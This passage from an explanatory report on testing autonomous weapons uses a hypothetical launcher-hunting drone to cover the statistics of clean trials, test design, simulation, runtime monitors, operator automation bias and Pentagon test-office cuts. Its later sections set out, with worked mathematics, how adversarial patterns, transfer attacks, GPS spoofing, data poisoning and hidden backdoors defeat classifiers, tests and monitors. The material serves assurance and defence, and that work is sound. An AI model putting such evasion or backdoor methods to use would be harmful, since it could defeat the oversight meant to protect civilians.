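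An emergent effect can also be easy to test for. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, neither automatic mode nor standby could have caused the accidental launch on its own, so the launch came from the interaction between them. A crew on a test range could have found this interaction in an afternoon by simulating a false missile track and ordering a launcher to ready. But someone would first have had to suspect that a safety precaution had turned that order into a command to fire.

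## What testing and human supervision can catch

Testers can run a weapon many times and count its failures even when they are not looking for a particular interaction. If they see no failures over many runs, they learn something about the failure rate, but less than they might expect from such a long record.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the launcher-hunting drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher with probability p on each pass. The chance of no mistakes in n independent passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the drone makes no mistakes in n test passes, statisticians conventionally use a 95 per cent upper bound on p, which is the value of p that would give such a record a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

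Three hundred passes without a mistake therefore support an error rate of at most 1 per cent, and about 30,000 support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. At ten passes a day, the longer trial would take more than eight years. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of passes, so testers would then need about 47,000 passes to support 1 in 10,000.

Armed forces already demand failure rates far too low to prove by trials alone. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, have studied the problem for the Pentagon. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out that officials field systems containing explosives only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million. Showing that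 through trials would take 3 million to 30 million runs without such a failure. Engineers instead combine design analysis, component tests and trials in a written argument for safety, known as an assurance case.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fly the drone thirty times over each of ten lorries, and it always treats the same lorry the same way, they have 300 passes but only ten independent trials. Ten trials without an error cannot rule out an error rate of about 26 per cent.

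Trials must also match the conditions of use. Suppose the drone never errs over grass but misidentifies one lorry in ten over snow. It makes no errors in 300 summer passes, and the 1 per cent bound is correct for summer. But if a fifth of wartime passes are over snow, the drone errs on 2 per cent of all passes, twice the supposed maximum. In a winter campaign with snow on every pass, it errs on 10 per cent. Testers could avoid this by flying the same share of trials over snow as in wartime, but Sparrow and colleagues think nobody is likely to know the right mix of conditions for an autonomous system, even without an adversary.

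An enemy can change how often test conditions occur in the field, and can also deliberately create the rare ones that make the system fail. Suppose a particular printed pattern, in a particular light, makes the drone attack a bus, and that this combination occurs by chance once in a million passes. Thirty thousand random test passes would have a 3 per cent chance of including it, but an enemy could print the pattern, wait for the light and present it on every pass. The bound applies to the average failure rate over the conditions that testers sampled, so it does not limit the failure rate when an enemy picks the worst condition available.

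### Twenty yes-or-no conditions

Testers cannot find the worst combination of conditions by trying them all. Suppose they describe each flight by 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, jamming or a second drone nearby. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so 20 conditions give 1,048,576. At ten flights a day, flying each combination once would take 287 years. A simulator that ran one combination a second would finish in 12 days, but ten more conditions would raise that to 34 years.

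Real conditions, such as the angle of the sun, can take many more than two values. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, lists factors from humidity to wildlife and puts the total at "billions to trillions of combinations".

A much smaller set of flights can still be useful. One common plan is to test every pair of conditions in all four settings (both present, neither present, and each one without the other). Three conditions, such as snow, jamming and a second drone, have eight combinations, but four flights are enough to cover every pair. One flight has none of the three conditions, and each of the others has a different two. The reduction in flights grows with the number of conditions, since eight well-chosen flights cover every pair among twenty conditions.

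A test plan based on pairs of conditions catches any fault that two conditions reliably produce together. It can miss a fault that needs three, because none of the four flights combines snow, jamming and a second drone. In John Hawley's account, the accidental Patriot launch needed automatic mode, a launcher at "ready" and a threat on the screen, so a plan based on pairs could have left out the combination that caused the launch.

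Covering pairs is also a poor way to find faults that appear only sometimes, because each combination of two conditions occurs in only about two of the eight flights. If snow and jamming together make the drone err one time in ten, the chance of seeing the error in two flights is 19 per cent.

Testers can also leave conditions out of a test plan, and checklists help them avoid this. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for the research organisation CNA, lists 565 questions about risk, drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Contract writers can turn the questions into requirements, and commanders can use them before a mission. But even if a checklist included a question about patterned tarpaulins, testers would still have to work out which pattern to print.

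The more smoothly a system's behaviour changes between test conditions, the better a few flights can stand in for many. If an engine runs well at 100 metres and at 200, it will almost certainly run well at 150. A trained classifier, however, can give very different scores to two nearly identical images. For this reason, Sparrow and colleagues argued that the usual statistical test designs could not guarantee adequate coverage of complex autonomous systems. The Department of Defense still recommends these designs as an efficient way to find the factors that matter most.

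Both views can be right about the same drone. Its attack rule is a short list of comparisons, and testers can check the cases on either side of every threshold. IDA's researchers also class anti-lock brakes as easy to test. No test plan covers the classifier, so a reviewer should ask how much of the weapon's behaviour depends on it.

Engineers can also choose combinations to test by studying who controls what. In system-theoretic process analysis, they diagram every controller in the system, human or machine, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Then they ask how each command could cause harm. A command might be missing when it is needed, given when it is dangerous, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or not long enough. For example, an order to bring a launcher to ready might be given when doing so is dangerous.

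The Pentagon guidebook describes a team that applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before flight tests. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that the reviews had missed and made 49 changes to the test procedures. This is one case, and nobody knows how many issues the team itself missed.

### Simulation

In a good simulation, testers run the drone's actual software in an artificial world that supplies camera images, positions and radio messages. They can add fifty more drones by copying a file, which makes simulation well suited to finding emergent effects such as the two-drone loop. Testers can also mix real and simulated machines, as long as the simulated ones react to the real ones.

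All this assumes that the simulator includes whatever causes the failure. If the simulated radio delivers each message exactly once, testers will never see what happens when a real radio repeats one. A million simulated flights without a failure put the failure rate in the simulator below 3 in a million. That figure applies to the battlefield only to the extent that live flights show the simulator matches it.

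The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live trials. It wants testers to check that simulated results match live ones in their spread as well as their average, and it prefers government-owned simulators so that a developer's aims do not bias the results. It also notes that some decision software runs properly only in real time, which removes much of the advantage of simulating, and that vendors may refuse to hand over their software. The most serious gap is in simulating opponents, who hide their plans and deliberately mislead observers, so a simulated enemy is partly guesswork.

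### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing deliberately searches for conditions in which a system performs badly, rather than choosing conditions at random. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning. A program chooses the surroundings for a simulated mission and receives a reward when the autonomous system does badly.

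A simpler search shows why this can save so much time. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations makes the drone attack a bus, and that each correct setting raises the launcher score a little. A program that changes one condition at a time, and keeps every change that raises the score, finds the combination in about 20 runs. Trying combinations at random would take about 727,000 runs for an even chance of finding it. The faster search works only because each correct setting raises the score. A backdoor has no effect until its whole trigger appears, so getting part of the trigger right would not raise the score.

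Haugh and colleagues mention a prototype, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, that searches a simulation for conditions in which a system performs badly or responds sharply to small changes. Testers then repeat those cases in real flights and use the results to correct the simulation.

This kind of search cannot give a failure rate, because it focuses on conditions where failures are likely. Someone who knows the theatre of war must judge whether those conditions could occur there. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C. An army can accept that weakness, because heavy rain does not fall at that temperature. The patterned tarpaulin is different because an enemy can make one deliberately, even if the pattern would rarely occur by chance.

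If a team searches for vulnerabilities and finds none, this shows only that the team failed to break the system. According to Pentagon guidance, few proven test techniques exist for these vulnerabilities.

### Instruments inside the system

In an ordinary trial, engineers record whether the drone attacked. With cognitive instrumentation, they also record the software's internal steps, such as which objects it detected, how it scored them and which options it rejected. If the drone attacks the farm lorry, the log shows camera scores of 0.60 and a combined score of 0.96, so engineers can examine the message exchange first. If it attacks the bus, the log shows that the classifier itself returned 0.97.

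These records also make trials without failures more informative. In 300 passes without an attack, the launcher score may have stayed below 0.20, or it may have reached 0.89 forty times. Testers would count zero failures in both cases, but in the second, a small change could lead the drone to make a series of wrong strikes.

The records are harder to interpret when the fault lies inside a trained model. Haugh and colleagues note that it takes many steps to get from a list of the weights in layer 17 of a network to a statement such as "it recognises cats by their ears and colouring". They cite image software that distinguished American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. It would have scored well on test pictures with the same bias. An engineer could have discovered the problem by finding out which parts of the image affected the output, but not from a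 log of final scores alone.

Designers need to build in the recording points early, and on a small drone the recording equipment competes with other equipment for space, weight and power. In its 2025 guidance, the Pentagon identified no dedicated resources for the method and referred readers to research on explaining AI outputs.

### Runtime assurance

If testers cannot show that complex software will always work as intended, engineers can use runtime assurance, in which a small, trusted monitor checks the software during operation and overrides it when it exceeds set limits. On the launcher drone, the monitor could read the position, speed and clock many times a second. If the drone flies at 50 metres a second and needs four seconds to turn, the monitor must take over at least 200 metres before the edge of the permitted square. It could also keep the warhead disarmed outside the square or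 after the forty minutes expire.

The monitor has only a few fixed rules, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the classifier. They may also be able to use formal methods to prove mathematically that it can never enter certain forbidden states. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a gun that cannot fire while its turret is turning. Such proofs work only for fairly small systems, and any change to the software may invalidate them.

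In the Pentagon's view, officials can then accept weaker evidence about the complex software because the monitor catches it when it goes outside its limits. That is reasonable for limits on place and time, but much less convincing for the identity of the target. To reliably distinguish a bus from a launcher, a monitor would need a classifier at least as good as the one it was checking, so it would no longer be simple.

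The monitor also needs accurate inputs. If it gets the drone's position from the same satellite receiver as the controller, one false signal can give both the wrong position, and the drone can leave the square without the monitor detecting it. A separate inertial unit would help until its small errors added up.

It can also be hard to decide what a system should do after an override. The drone can climb away or crash in an empty field. A system defending a base against missiles has no such safe choice, because the people it protects may die if it holds fire. Haugh and colleagues add that an enemy could deliberately trigger the fail-safe behaviour. For example, if drones turn back whenever their position looks doubtful, an enemy can repel them just by disrupting their positioning.

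### Testing that continues

Retraining can introduce new mistakes, so 30,000 clean passes by one version of the classifier put no firm bound on the next version's error rate. The count of clean trials has to restart with each version, and an army that updates its drones every two weeks cannot fly 30,000 passes between updates.

In continuous testing, testers rerun a set of automated trials on each version, mostly in simulation, and use the results to design the next set. This catches faults that an update introduces only if an existing trial can reveal them. Developers can reduce the work by keeping critical software, such as flight control, separate from the rest, so that a change to a map display does not require new trials of the attack rule.

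The Pentagon also wants testing to continue after units receive the weapon, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are rare. Teams playing the enemy keep attacking the fielded system while others study its records. This requires getting the records back, which is difficult when a weapon destroys its own camera. According to the guidebook, contracts may not pay for continuous testing, and current policy does not always support it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Pentagon add iterative testing and regular user feedback to its rules. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

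Commanders can also release a weapon's functions in stages. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* draws on a 2021 proposal to treat weapons somewhat like junior doctors, who take on riskier work without supervision only as they gain experience. The army might first use the launcher drone over empty desert, with an operator approving each strike, while testers continue to study the functions it has not yet released. Each mission without errors would add evidence that the drone is reliable over desert, but even a thousand would provide almost no evidence of how it would perform in a market town.

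### The office that oversees the trials

All these methods need people who can plan trials and challenge the results. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides the Pentagon's independent check. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reduce the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

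The office lost most of its civilians, whichever of two counts of its earlier staff is used. Military Times reported 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. One gap was in electronic warfare, which deals with jamming and false signals. Staff told the auditors that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The public accounts do not name a weapon that has done so because of the cuts.

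The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 to 173, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). GAO (2026) attributes the decline to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Even so, there are now nearly six programmes for each authorised civilian post, compared with about two before. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of a fast-track purchasing route, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. People who want to field new drones quickly might use this kind of route.

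The cuts also removed senior civilians. Warren's letter quotes GAO's finding that these officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A test report has little effect if those leaders can ignore the person who delivers it. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires. IDA, whose researchers wrote the papers on autonomous systems discussed above, was still working out how the order would affect it.

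The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website, so readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable for new findings, since an enemy who read that a drone fails under a certain kind of jamming would know what to build. It is weaker for reports that had been public for years, because any interested government has presumably copied them.

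The services still run their own trials, so the cuts mainly make it less likely that someone outside a programme will ask about trials that were not run.

### The operator as the last check

A person who checks each target could catch some of the mistakes that trials miss, but the benefit depends heavily on how many of the machine's mistakes that person catches. If the drone picks a wrong target on one pass in 1,000 and the operator catches nine out of ten mistakes, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000. If the operator catches only three out of ten, it falls to about 1 in 1,400.

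Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

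Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them, so their results cannot show that a short course on AI would make operators too trusting. Testing operators after such a course would still be worthwhile. Participants' answers also depended on whether the aid was described as highly trained and tested. If the same holds for soldiers, telling a crew that their weapon has passed a rigorous review could make them check it less closely.

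*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, that simulated strike decisions. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random recommendation. When it contradicted their decision, participants reversed that decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

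The task was designed to leave people unsure, and it is sensible for an unsure person to take advice from someone they believe is competent. An operator with ten seconds of clear video would have better grounds to reject the advice. Neither experiment reproduced the work of a trained crew using its own equipment, so testers should not use the figures directly in a weapon's safety case. The figures are a good reason to measure the catch rate on the actual weapon.

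Measuring how often an operator catches the drone's mistakes takes less effort than most testing, because testers can plant mistakes instead of waiting for them. For example, they can show the operator a bus labelled "launcher, 0.97". By the 3/n rule, an operator who catches all of 30 planted errors probably misses no more than one in ten. Testers would have to hide the errors among hundreds of correct recommendations, over shifts of realistic length, so that the operator doesn't expect them. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. An operator may catch every mislabelled bus in good light but miss a mislabelled lorry at dusk, because the poor image that caused the classifier's error can mislead her too.

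### Too little time, or no link

Operators also need enough time to check each target. If one operator supervises twenty drones and each proposes a target every five minutes, four proposals arrive per minute on average, which leaves 15 seconds for each. If six arrive together, the last waits 75 seconds, during which a real launcher could drive away, so the operator is under pressure to hurry. An operator who only monitors the drones, without approving each strike, may have only the duration of a drone's final dive to notice a mistake and stop it.

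Sparrow and colleagues warn that machine decisions may sometimes be too fast or too remote for people to oversee adequately. They mention a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver, whose job was to watch that one car, had been looking at her phone.

A remote operator also depends on a radio link. If the link is down on a fifth of passes, and the drone may attack without her during those passes, an operator who catches nine mistakes in ten can no longer keep the rate of wrong strikes at 1 in 10,000. It rises to about 1 in 3,600. This calculation assumes that lost links and wrong targets are unrelated, but an enemy could jam the link whenever a patterned tarpaulin is on display, removing the operator from exactly the attacks she would have stopped. Testing the jammer and the tarpaulin on separate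 days may miss this problem, because the drone may cope with the jamming and the operator may catch the mistake the tarpaulin causes.

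## How manipulated data misleads a system

An enemy could attack the launcher-hunting drone at several points. A jammer drowns out radio signals, and a patterned tarpaulin changes the light that reaches the camera. The enemy could also alter the data passing from the camera to the classifier, or tamper with the training images months before the drone flies. Each attack requires different knowledge and access, so reviewers can judge which are realistic by asking what the enemy could learn and reach.

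Enemies also have different aims. Puscas compares attacks on AI with attacks on other computer systems, which can target integrity, availability or confidentiality. An integrity attack makes the drone mistake a bus for a launcher, or the reverse. An availability attack leaves the drone unable to do its job. A confidentiality attack reveals how the drone works. This does no direct damage but can make the other attacks far easier.

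### Decoys, camouflage and staged scenes

A decoy gives the sensors something that resembles a target. An inflatable launcher with a heater inside might score 0.95 as a launcher on the drone's classifier, and a person looking at the same images might agree with the label. Camouflage hides the features that would raise a real launcher's score. To use either, the enemy has to control the ground the drone flies over and know which sensors it carries, since a dummy without the heater might fool the daylight camera but not the infrared one. The enemy needs to know almost nothing about the drone's software.

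It is often easy for an enemy to control the ground where an autonomous system operates. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks points out that armies most want to send autonomous machines into areas the enemy holds or contests, because those are the most dangerous places for soldiers. The enemy also has the most influence there over what the machines' sensors record.

An enemy can even mislead a system with accurate data. The drone never attacks within 200 metres of a listed protected place, so an enemy who worked out this rule could protect launchers by parking them beside a clinic, and every measurement would still be correct. Paul Scharre, quoted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls exploiting predictable behaviour in this way "behavioral hacking". This is a problem for reviewers, because they want a weapon to be predictable to its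 own side.

A printed pattern is also a physical object in the scene, but it doesn't have to look like a launcher. It exploits how the model turns pixels into a score, so its designer needs access to the model or a good substitute.

### Jamming and spoofing

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver uses. Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from the drone is a thousand times closer, so it could match the satellite signal's strength at the receiver with a millionth of the power. Real jammers need more power because receivers are good at picking a known signal out of noise, but the enemy still needs only the right frequency and a transmitter within range. The drone usually detects that it has lost the signal, but its software must then respond.

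Spoofing a satellite navigation receiver is harder to notice than jamming it because the receiver continues to report a position. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, which travels 300 metres in a microsecond. A spoofer sends imitation signals whose timings fit a different place. This requires knowing the signal's format, which is public for civilian services. Military signals are encrypted, so an enemy without the key cannot imitate them, but it may still mislead some receivers by recording real signals and rebroadcasting them late.

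If a false signal shifts the drone's computed position three kilometres east, the permitted square and the protected places on its map no longer match the ground below. The drone could be above a clinic while its software calculates that the clinic is three kilometres away. An attack could then hit the clinic even if the classifier labels every vehicle correctly.

Radar also depends on timing, since it measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. A device that records a radar pulse and sends back a copy ten microseconds late creates a false object 1.5 kilometres behind itself. An enemy can also jam radio messages between drones or try to forge them. Encryption makes forgery difficult, but it does not stop jamming. It also offers little protection against a captured drone that still holds valid keys, because other drones would accept its false reports.

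### The mathematics of evasion

The error that engineers reduce when they train a classifier is called its loss. They hold the images fixed and adjust the parameters. In an evasion attack, the enemy holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem in essentially this form:

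maximise L(w, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here L is the loss, w the model's parameters, x the original image and y its correct label. The enemy chooses δ, a list of changes with one entry per pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

A very simple classifier shows why small changes to an image can be enough to mislead a system. Suppose it takes an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives it 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds the results to get a raw score s, then uses the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to convert s into an estimated probability that the object is a launcher. For one picture of a bus, the raw score is −1 and the estimated probability is 27 per cent.

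Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01. The enemy brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the raw score, by an average of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so 10,000 changes raise it by 2, from −1 to +1. The probability rises from 27 to 73 per cent. The loss, taken as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, rises from 0.31 to 1.31. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.02 is about five levels, which a person would probably not notice.

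*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for reversing the sign of a linear score. The attacker changes each input by twice the size of the score, divided by the total size of all the weights. Here the score is −1 and the weights total 100, so the change is 0.02 per pixel. The drone's threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2, so the enemy would need to change each pixel by about 0.032 to reach it.

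Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.02, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. With all the weights at 0.01, the typical net shift is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, so the probability stays at about 27 per cent. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that the effect of a deliberate change can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The typical effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. A tester who added noise to thousands of images could find no errors and wrongly conclude that small changes are harmless.

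### From the simple model to deep networks

A modern image classifier is a deep network, which passes the image through many layers of calculation instead of one weighted sum. In place of the weights, an attacker can use the network's gradient, a list showing how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues change every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction given by the gradient. Mądry and colleagues take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one and cut back any change that exceeds ε.

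A search like this could get stuck on a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues ran theirs from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images with similar losses, so an attacker probably doesn't need a lucky start. The search could still have missed a rare input with a much higher loss.

Researchers disagree about why deep networks are so vulnerable to manipulated data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions. This contradicts the explanation, although attacks based on it still work.

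Gilmer, Metz and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). For a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions, they proved a limit on how far a typical point can be from the nearest mistake. The limit depends on the model's error rate but not on its design, so even a model that rarely errs has mistakes close to most points. The proof covers only the artificial data. If the same were true of photographs, an army could not remove this weakness without drastically reducing ordinary errors. Testers can use the gradient search whichever explanation is right.

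### What the attacker must know and reach

In a white-box attack, the enemy has the full model and can compute the gradient directly. To do this to the drone, the enemy would have to extract the parameters from a captured machine or steal them from the developer. In a black-box attack, the enemy cannot inspect the model but may be able to feed it images and read its outputs. The enemy can then estimate the gradient by changing an image slightly and checking whether the launcher score rises. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such trials.

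An enemy with a captured drone on a workbench might run 1,000 images through it in minutes. Without one, the enemy would have to lay out tarpaulins and watch what passing drones do. Each trial would take hours and show only whether the drone attacked.

The enemy must also be able to change the input. Altering every pixel requires access to the data between the camera and the model, and someone with that much access could probably sabotage the drone more simply. A tarpaulin changes only the pixels it covers. If it fills a quarter of the image, it changes 2,500 inputs instead of 10,000, so each pixel must change by 0.08 instead of 0.02 to move the raw score by 2. A person would notice the larger change more easily, but that matters only if a person looks. Researchers often keep ε small to study changes that people cannot see, but an enemy facing an unsupervised drone can use a pattern that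 anyone would find strange.

### How a pattern survives changes of angle and light

A pattern designed for a single photograph often fails when the camera moves, because each view turns the same paint into different pixels. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by building the variation into the calculation. At each step, a computer generates random views of the object, with different angles, distances, lighting and camera noise. It then adjusts the pattern to improve the average result across those views:

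maximise the average, over views t, of log P(target label | t(x′))

In this formula, x′ is the pattern, t(x′) is the image the camera would record in a particular view, and P is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's target label. Athalye and colleagues call the method expectation over transformation. They also allowed for inaccurate colour printing, and made a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in most photographs.

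Suppose one pattern gives the bus a launcher probability of 0.97 from one angle and 0.10 from nine others, while a second pattern gives it 0.80 from all ten. The second has the better average but never reaches the drone's threshold of 0.90. Making a pattern work from a wider range of views generally takes a larger change to the object. The drone's requirement that the score stay above 0.90 for two seconds therefore makes the attack harder, because at 50 metres a second the drone covers 100 metres in that time and its view of the bus changes throughout.

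### Why attacks transfer between models

An enemy that has neither the drone nor its model can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, on its own pictures of launchers, lorries and buses. It designs the pattern against the surrogate and hopes that the pattern also works on the drone. Such attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task on similar images tend to learn similar functions, so a change that raises the score in one is likely to raise it in the other.

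In the linear example, the result depends on how closely the surrogate's weights match those of the drone's model. Suppose each model has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and the signs match for 75 per cent of the pixels. The enemy changes each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the surrogate's score. In the drone's model, 7,500 of these changes raise the score and 2,500 lower it. The net shift is 1, compared with 2 if all the signs matched, and it raises the launcher probability from 27 to 50 per cent. Doubling the change to 0.04 brings the shift back to 2. If only half the signs matched, the changes would cancel out and the pattern would work no better than noise.

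*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies three factors that affect whether an attack built on a surrogate model also works on the target: how closely the two models' gradients align, how sharply the target responds to changes in its input, and how erratic the surrogate's loss is. Simpler surrogates usually work better because a complicated one can have quirks, and a pattern that exploits a quirk may fail on any other model. Attackers also do better if they push the surrogate as far into error as the limit on input changes allows, which leaves a margin for differences between the models.

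Keeping the drone's model secret therefore gives only partial protection. Lorries and buses are easy to photograph, and pictures of many military vehicles are public.

### Poisoning the training data

An enemy that can tamper with the training data can create a weakness in the system instead of searching for one. It might bribe a contractor who labels images, post altered pictures on websites where developers collect data, or break into a supplier's computers. ARI says it is unclear whether current checks on where training data come from are good enough for critical military uses.

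The crudest kind of poisoning damages the whole model, for example by giving many images the wrong labels. Testers can usually detect this because accuracy drops sharply. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen objects, so average accuracy hardly moves. In the clean-label version, the attacker supplies altered images that somebody else then labels correctly, and the alterations still shift the trained model.

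A poisoning attack is harder to compute than an evasion attack. The attacker wants training images that maximise the model's loss on some later input, but that loss depends on the model's parameters, which in turn depend on the images chosen. Demontis and colleagues treat this as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Each time the attacker adjusts a training image, it must estimate how the whole model would change.

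When an army retrains its models on combat data, an enemy has another way to corrupt them. NIST describes a similar problem in software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain this software on readings from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in the equipment. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the software later misses a real attack. An enemy could likewise stage scenes that it expects the army to record, mislabel and train on, without access to the army's computers.

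### Why a backdoor passes accuracy tests

An enemy needs access twice to exploit a backdoor planted through training data, first to tamper with the data and later to put the trigger where the drone's sensors will record it. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, and the enemy adds 100 pictures of buses with a small yellow square on the roof, all labelled "launcher". The square is the only consistent difference between these buses and the correctly labelled ones. Training can therefore reduce the loss by giving the square a large weight. In a simple model, the result might be:

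raw score = ordinary score + 6t

where t is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it is absent. A plain bus with an ordinary score of −3 has a launcher probability of 5 per cent. With the square on its roof, its raw score is +3 and the probability is 95 per cent, enough for the drone to attack.

Testers now try the model on 30,000 clean images. In all of them t is 0, so the extra term disappears and the results are exactly what they would be without the backdoor. Testing another million clean images would make no difference. A real network uses the same parameters to recognise both the trigger and ordinary objects, so the backdoor can affect results on clean images, but the effect can be small. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to misread road signs that carried a small sticker, while its accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1 per cent.

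Gu and colleagues were concerned about customers who pay an outside company to train a model or download a ready-made one. These customers typically accept a model if it scores well on test images they kept back, and a backdoored model can do that. Retraining the model may not remove the backdoor. In their experiment, a backdoor in a model for American traffic signs still caused errors after the model was retrained on Swedish ones.

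Inspecting the model might not reveal a backdoor either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by trying inputs, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its output only if the input contains a valid signature, so finding a trigger without the key would be as hard as forging a signature. For certain simple types of network, they also constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with all the parameters and the training data.

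That stronger proof does not cover the large networks that a drone would probably use. A signature that depends on exact pixel values would also be unlikely to survive being painted on a roof and filmed from the air. The result is more worrying for digital inputs, such as messages and map files, because an attacker can control their contents exactly.

### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor can force the enemy to mislead two instruments at once. A printed tarpaulin that fools the daylight camera may not affect the infrared image, which records heat. Suppose the drone attacks only if both cameras give a launcher score of at least 0.90, and the enemy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each one. If fooling one does not change the chance of fooling the other, the enemy has a 9 per cent chance of fooling both.

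How much protection a second camera adds depends largely on how the software combines the readings. Suppose it adds the two raw scores and attacks when the total reaches 2.2. A bus that scores −1 on each camera starts at −2. The enemy can ignore the infrared camera and cause an attack by raising the daylight score by 4.2. If the drone had only the daylight camera, the enemy would need to raise the score by 3.2, so the second camera increases the required change by less than a third. If the software instead attacks when either camera gives a high score, the enemy needs to fool only one of them, and its chance of success rises from 30 to 51 per cent.

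The two chances may not be independent, because an inflatable launcher with a heater inside can fool both cameras. NIST reports mixed results on whether models that combine several kinds of data resist attacks better. Some research suggests that they do, while other studies show that attackers can target all the inputs together.

Designers also have to decide what the drone does when a sensor fails or its sensors disagree. An enemy can exploit rules that would be reasonable for ordinary faults. If the drone carries on with one camera when the other is blind, an enemy who can fool only one camera can blind the other with smoke. If the drone instead holds fire whenever its cameras disagree, the same enemy can protect a real launcher by fooling that one camera.

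A drone can check its satellite position against its inertial unit, but the unit's errors build up over time, so the software has to allow some disagreement. If it accepts a gap that grows by one metre a second, a false satellite signal could shift the computed position by up to 2.4 kilometres during a forty-minute mission without setting off an alarm.

### How one false input spreads

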